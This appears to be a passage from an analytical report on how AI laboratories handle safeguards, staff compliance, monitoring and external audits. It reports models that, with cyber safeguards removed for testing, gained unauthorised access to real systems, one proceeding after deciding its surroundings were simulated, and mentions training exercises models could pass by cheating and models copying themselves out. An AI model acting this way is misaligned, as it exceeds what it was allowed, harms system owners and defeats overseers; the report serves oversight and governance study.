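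A company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that keeps quiet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, thezvi was alarmed by some of the document's contents but pointed out that Anthropic did not have to disclose them. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomed the reports in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own word.

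### When staff remove a safeguard for a test

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Testers had run the models without their usual cyber safeguards because refusals would have hidden how well the models could attack. A supplier's test environment was supposed to be closed, but someone had left it connected to the internet.

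Removing the safeguard was a permitted override, like bypassing an interlock under a permit, but the protection that should have replaced it failed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks everyone who tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to take three steps, none of which requires a better memory for policy: verify that the environment is closed before each evaluation, state in the prompt what is off limits, and run a monitor that ends the test if the model goes outside those limits.

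Detection was slow as well. A letter from Rep. Casar's office, in the US Congress, says that by Anthropic's account the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began to search its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic had been monitoring some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. If the sample was 5 per cent, it would have missed all three incidents about 86 per cent of the time. (The company has not said how large the sample was.)

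The August post also comes closest to published evidence on how a laboratory's staff treat a safeguard. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training exercises, such as those where a model can score well by cheating, and people then decide whether each flag is correct. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty exercises stayed in use. The dismissals were probably mistakes, since nothing suggests that the reviewers knew the flags were correct. The reviewers were also busy; by spring 2026, staff were producing exercises faster than the company could check them. In April the company froze changes for about a month and found problems in over 10 per cent of the exercises.

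Given the evidence from hospitals, workload and false alarms probably affect laboratory reviewers too. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. That could help, but running exercises less often or making the monitor more accurate might help more. The company does not report what share of flags reviewers dismissed, or how many of those dismissals were wrong.

Anthropic has also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. If each account had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of being misused by its owner or a thief, the chance of at least one misuse in a year would be about 18 per cent with 200 accounts and about 2 per cent with 20. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than it intends. The word "accidentally" suggests that these controls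 are meant to prevent errors, so a determined employee might still get round them.

Anthropic moved a security target in its published list of safety goals from May to September 2026. The company grades itself against these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described similar controls in a June 2024 post about securing its research systems. More than one person had to approve access to stored weights, permissions for sensitive resources expired, and research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. The post gives no figures for how often staff used or avoided these controls.

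OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, sets out who decides on a release. An internal safety group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Employees can report suspected breaches under a separate policy on raising concerns. As at Anthropic, top leaders can override the safeguards, and whether they do depends mainly on their own judgement and on whether the board would object.

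Google DeepMind ties its policy to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security at about SL2 for models that could significantly help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. SL2 is below the level at which RAND expects a laboratory to withstand insiders. These recommendations do not show what level Google's systems actually reach.

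Since 2019, Google's general engineering documents have described a system that checks, before a program runs on the company's internal machines, whether its code has been through the required review. In an emergency, an engineer can bypass the check through "break-glass" access, but this raises an alert and leaves a record for later audit. If xAI had used such a system for Grok's prompt, the person who made the change in May would have had to leave an emergency record or defeat a second control. The documents describe Google as a whole and do not show how much of DeepMind's work passes through the system.

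These documents from OpenAI and Google are between one and seven years old, and both companies may have changed their controls since.

### Checks from outside

A company that reports on itself can leave things out, so governments and other organisations have begun to add checks. Few of these checks examine how individual staff behave.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks developers to defend against insider threats, partly through background checks on staff and contractors who could access unreleased model weights. It also suggests anonymous surveys of whether staff understand the company's safety framework and know how to raise concerns. Such a survey would mostly measure what staff think they know, but no laboratory seems to publish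 even that now.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Earlier in September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see how staff handle an approval on an ordinary day, which a visiting auditor usually cannot, though staff may behave better when the evaluator is present.

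METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to unpublished material. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR was checking the company's reasoning, not its employees' conduct.

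Whistleblower protection matters most when a senior person overrides a safeguard, because a junior approver may have nobody above her to appeal to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on serious AI risks and report them, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic's policy also promises protection from retaliation, and requires reports about the responsible scaling officer to go to at least one board member. It is unknown whether staff trust these channels.

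### AI agents with staff-level access

Laboratories increasingly give AI agents the same access as employees, and Anthropic's policy already counts AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour its logs should reveal. The EU code also covers models that might copy themselves out of a company under insider threats. Treating agents as insiders is reasonable for access controls, since least privilege, two-party authorisation and logs that the user cannot alter work the same way for people and agents. Vetting carries over less well, because an agent has no employment history and thousands of copies may share the same fault. As with staff, stating a rule correctly is weak evidence that an agent will follow it. In one of the 2026 incidents, according to the company's account quoted in the letter from Rep. Casar's office, a model "correctly identified" that an action would be a real attack if its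 surroundings were real, then went ahead after concluding that they were simulated. Anthropic said in September that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

### The missing data on laboratory staff

No leading laboratory appears to have published staff test scores on its safety policy, figures for how often staff follow it, or a comparison of the two. In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to educate employees about insider risk, but it has not reported what they learned. It has reported that 5.2 per cent of its staff worked on security in May 2025, but this figure measures effort rather than knowledge or compliance.

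The companies probably hold most of the records that a study would need.

| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for access to weights | How often approvers refuse, and how long they take | An approver who defers may leave the same record as one who checks |
| Code and prompt changes made without review | Who skips review, and when | Misses changes made outside the system |
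| Flags that reviewers dismissed | How many a second reviewer would have upheld | Someone has to repeat the review without seeing the first decision |
| The list of exceptions to controls | How long each bypass stays open | Includes only the bypasses that someone declared |
| Reports of non-compliance | What colleagues notice | Depends on their willingness to report |
| Scores on tests of safety policy | Rule knowledge | Nearly everyone may pass |

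The first five are measures of compliance, and a researcher could compare them with the last. Range restriction would be a problem, and so would sample size. Detecting a weak correlation takes 300 or more people, and a laboratory that limits access to its weights well should have far fewer than that with access. Several laboratories would have to pool their records, which competitors may be reluctant to do.

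Testing the approvers would be easier. A laboratory could secretly send each of its 40 approvers five improper requests over a year, such as one from an engineer whose project has ended. If they approved 20 of the 200, the failure rate would be 10 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. Forty people are too few to show whether those who score better on tests of the rules refuse more often. But the laboratory would know how often requiring a second signature stops an improper request, and it could publish that figure without revealing how its security works.
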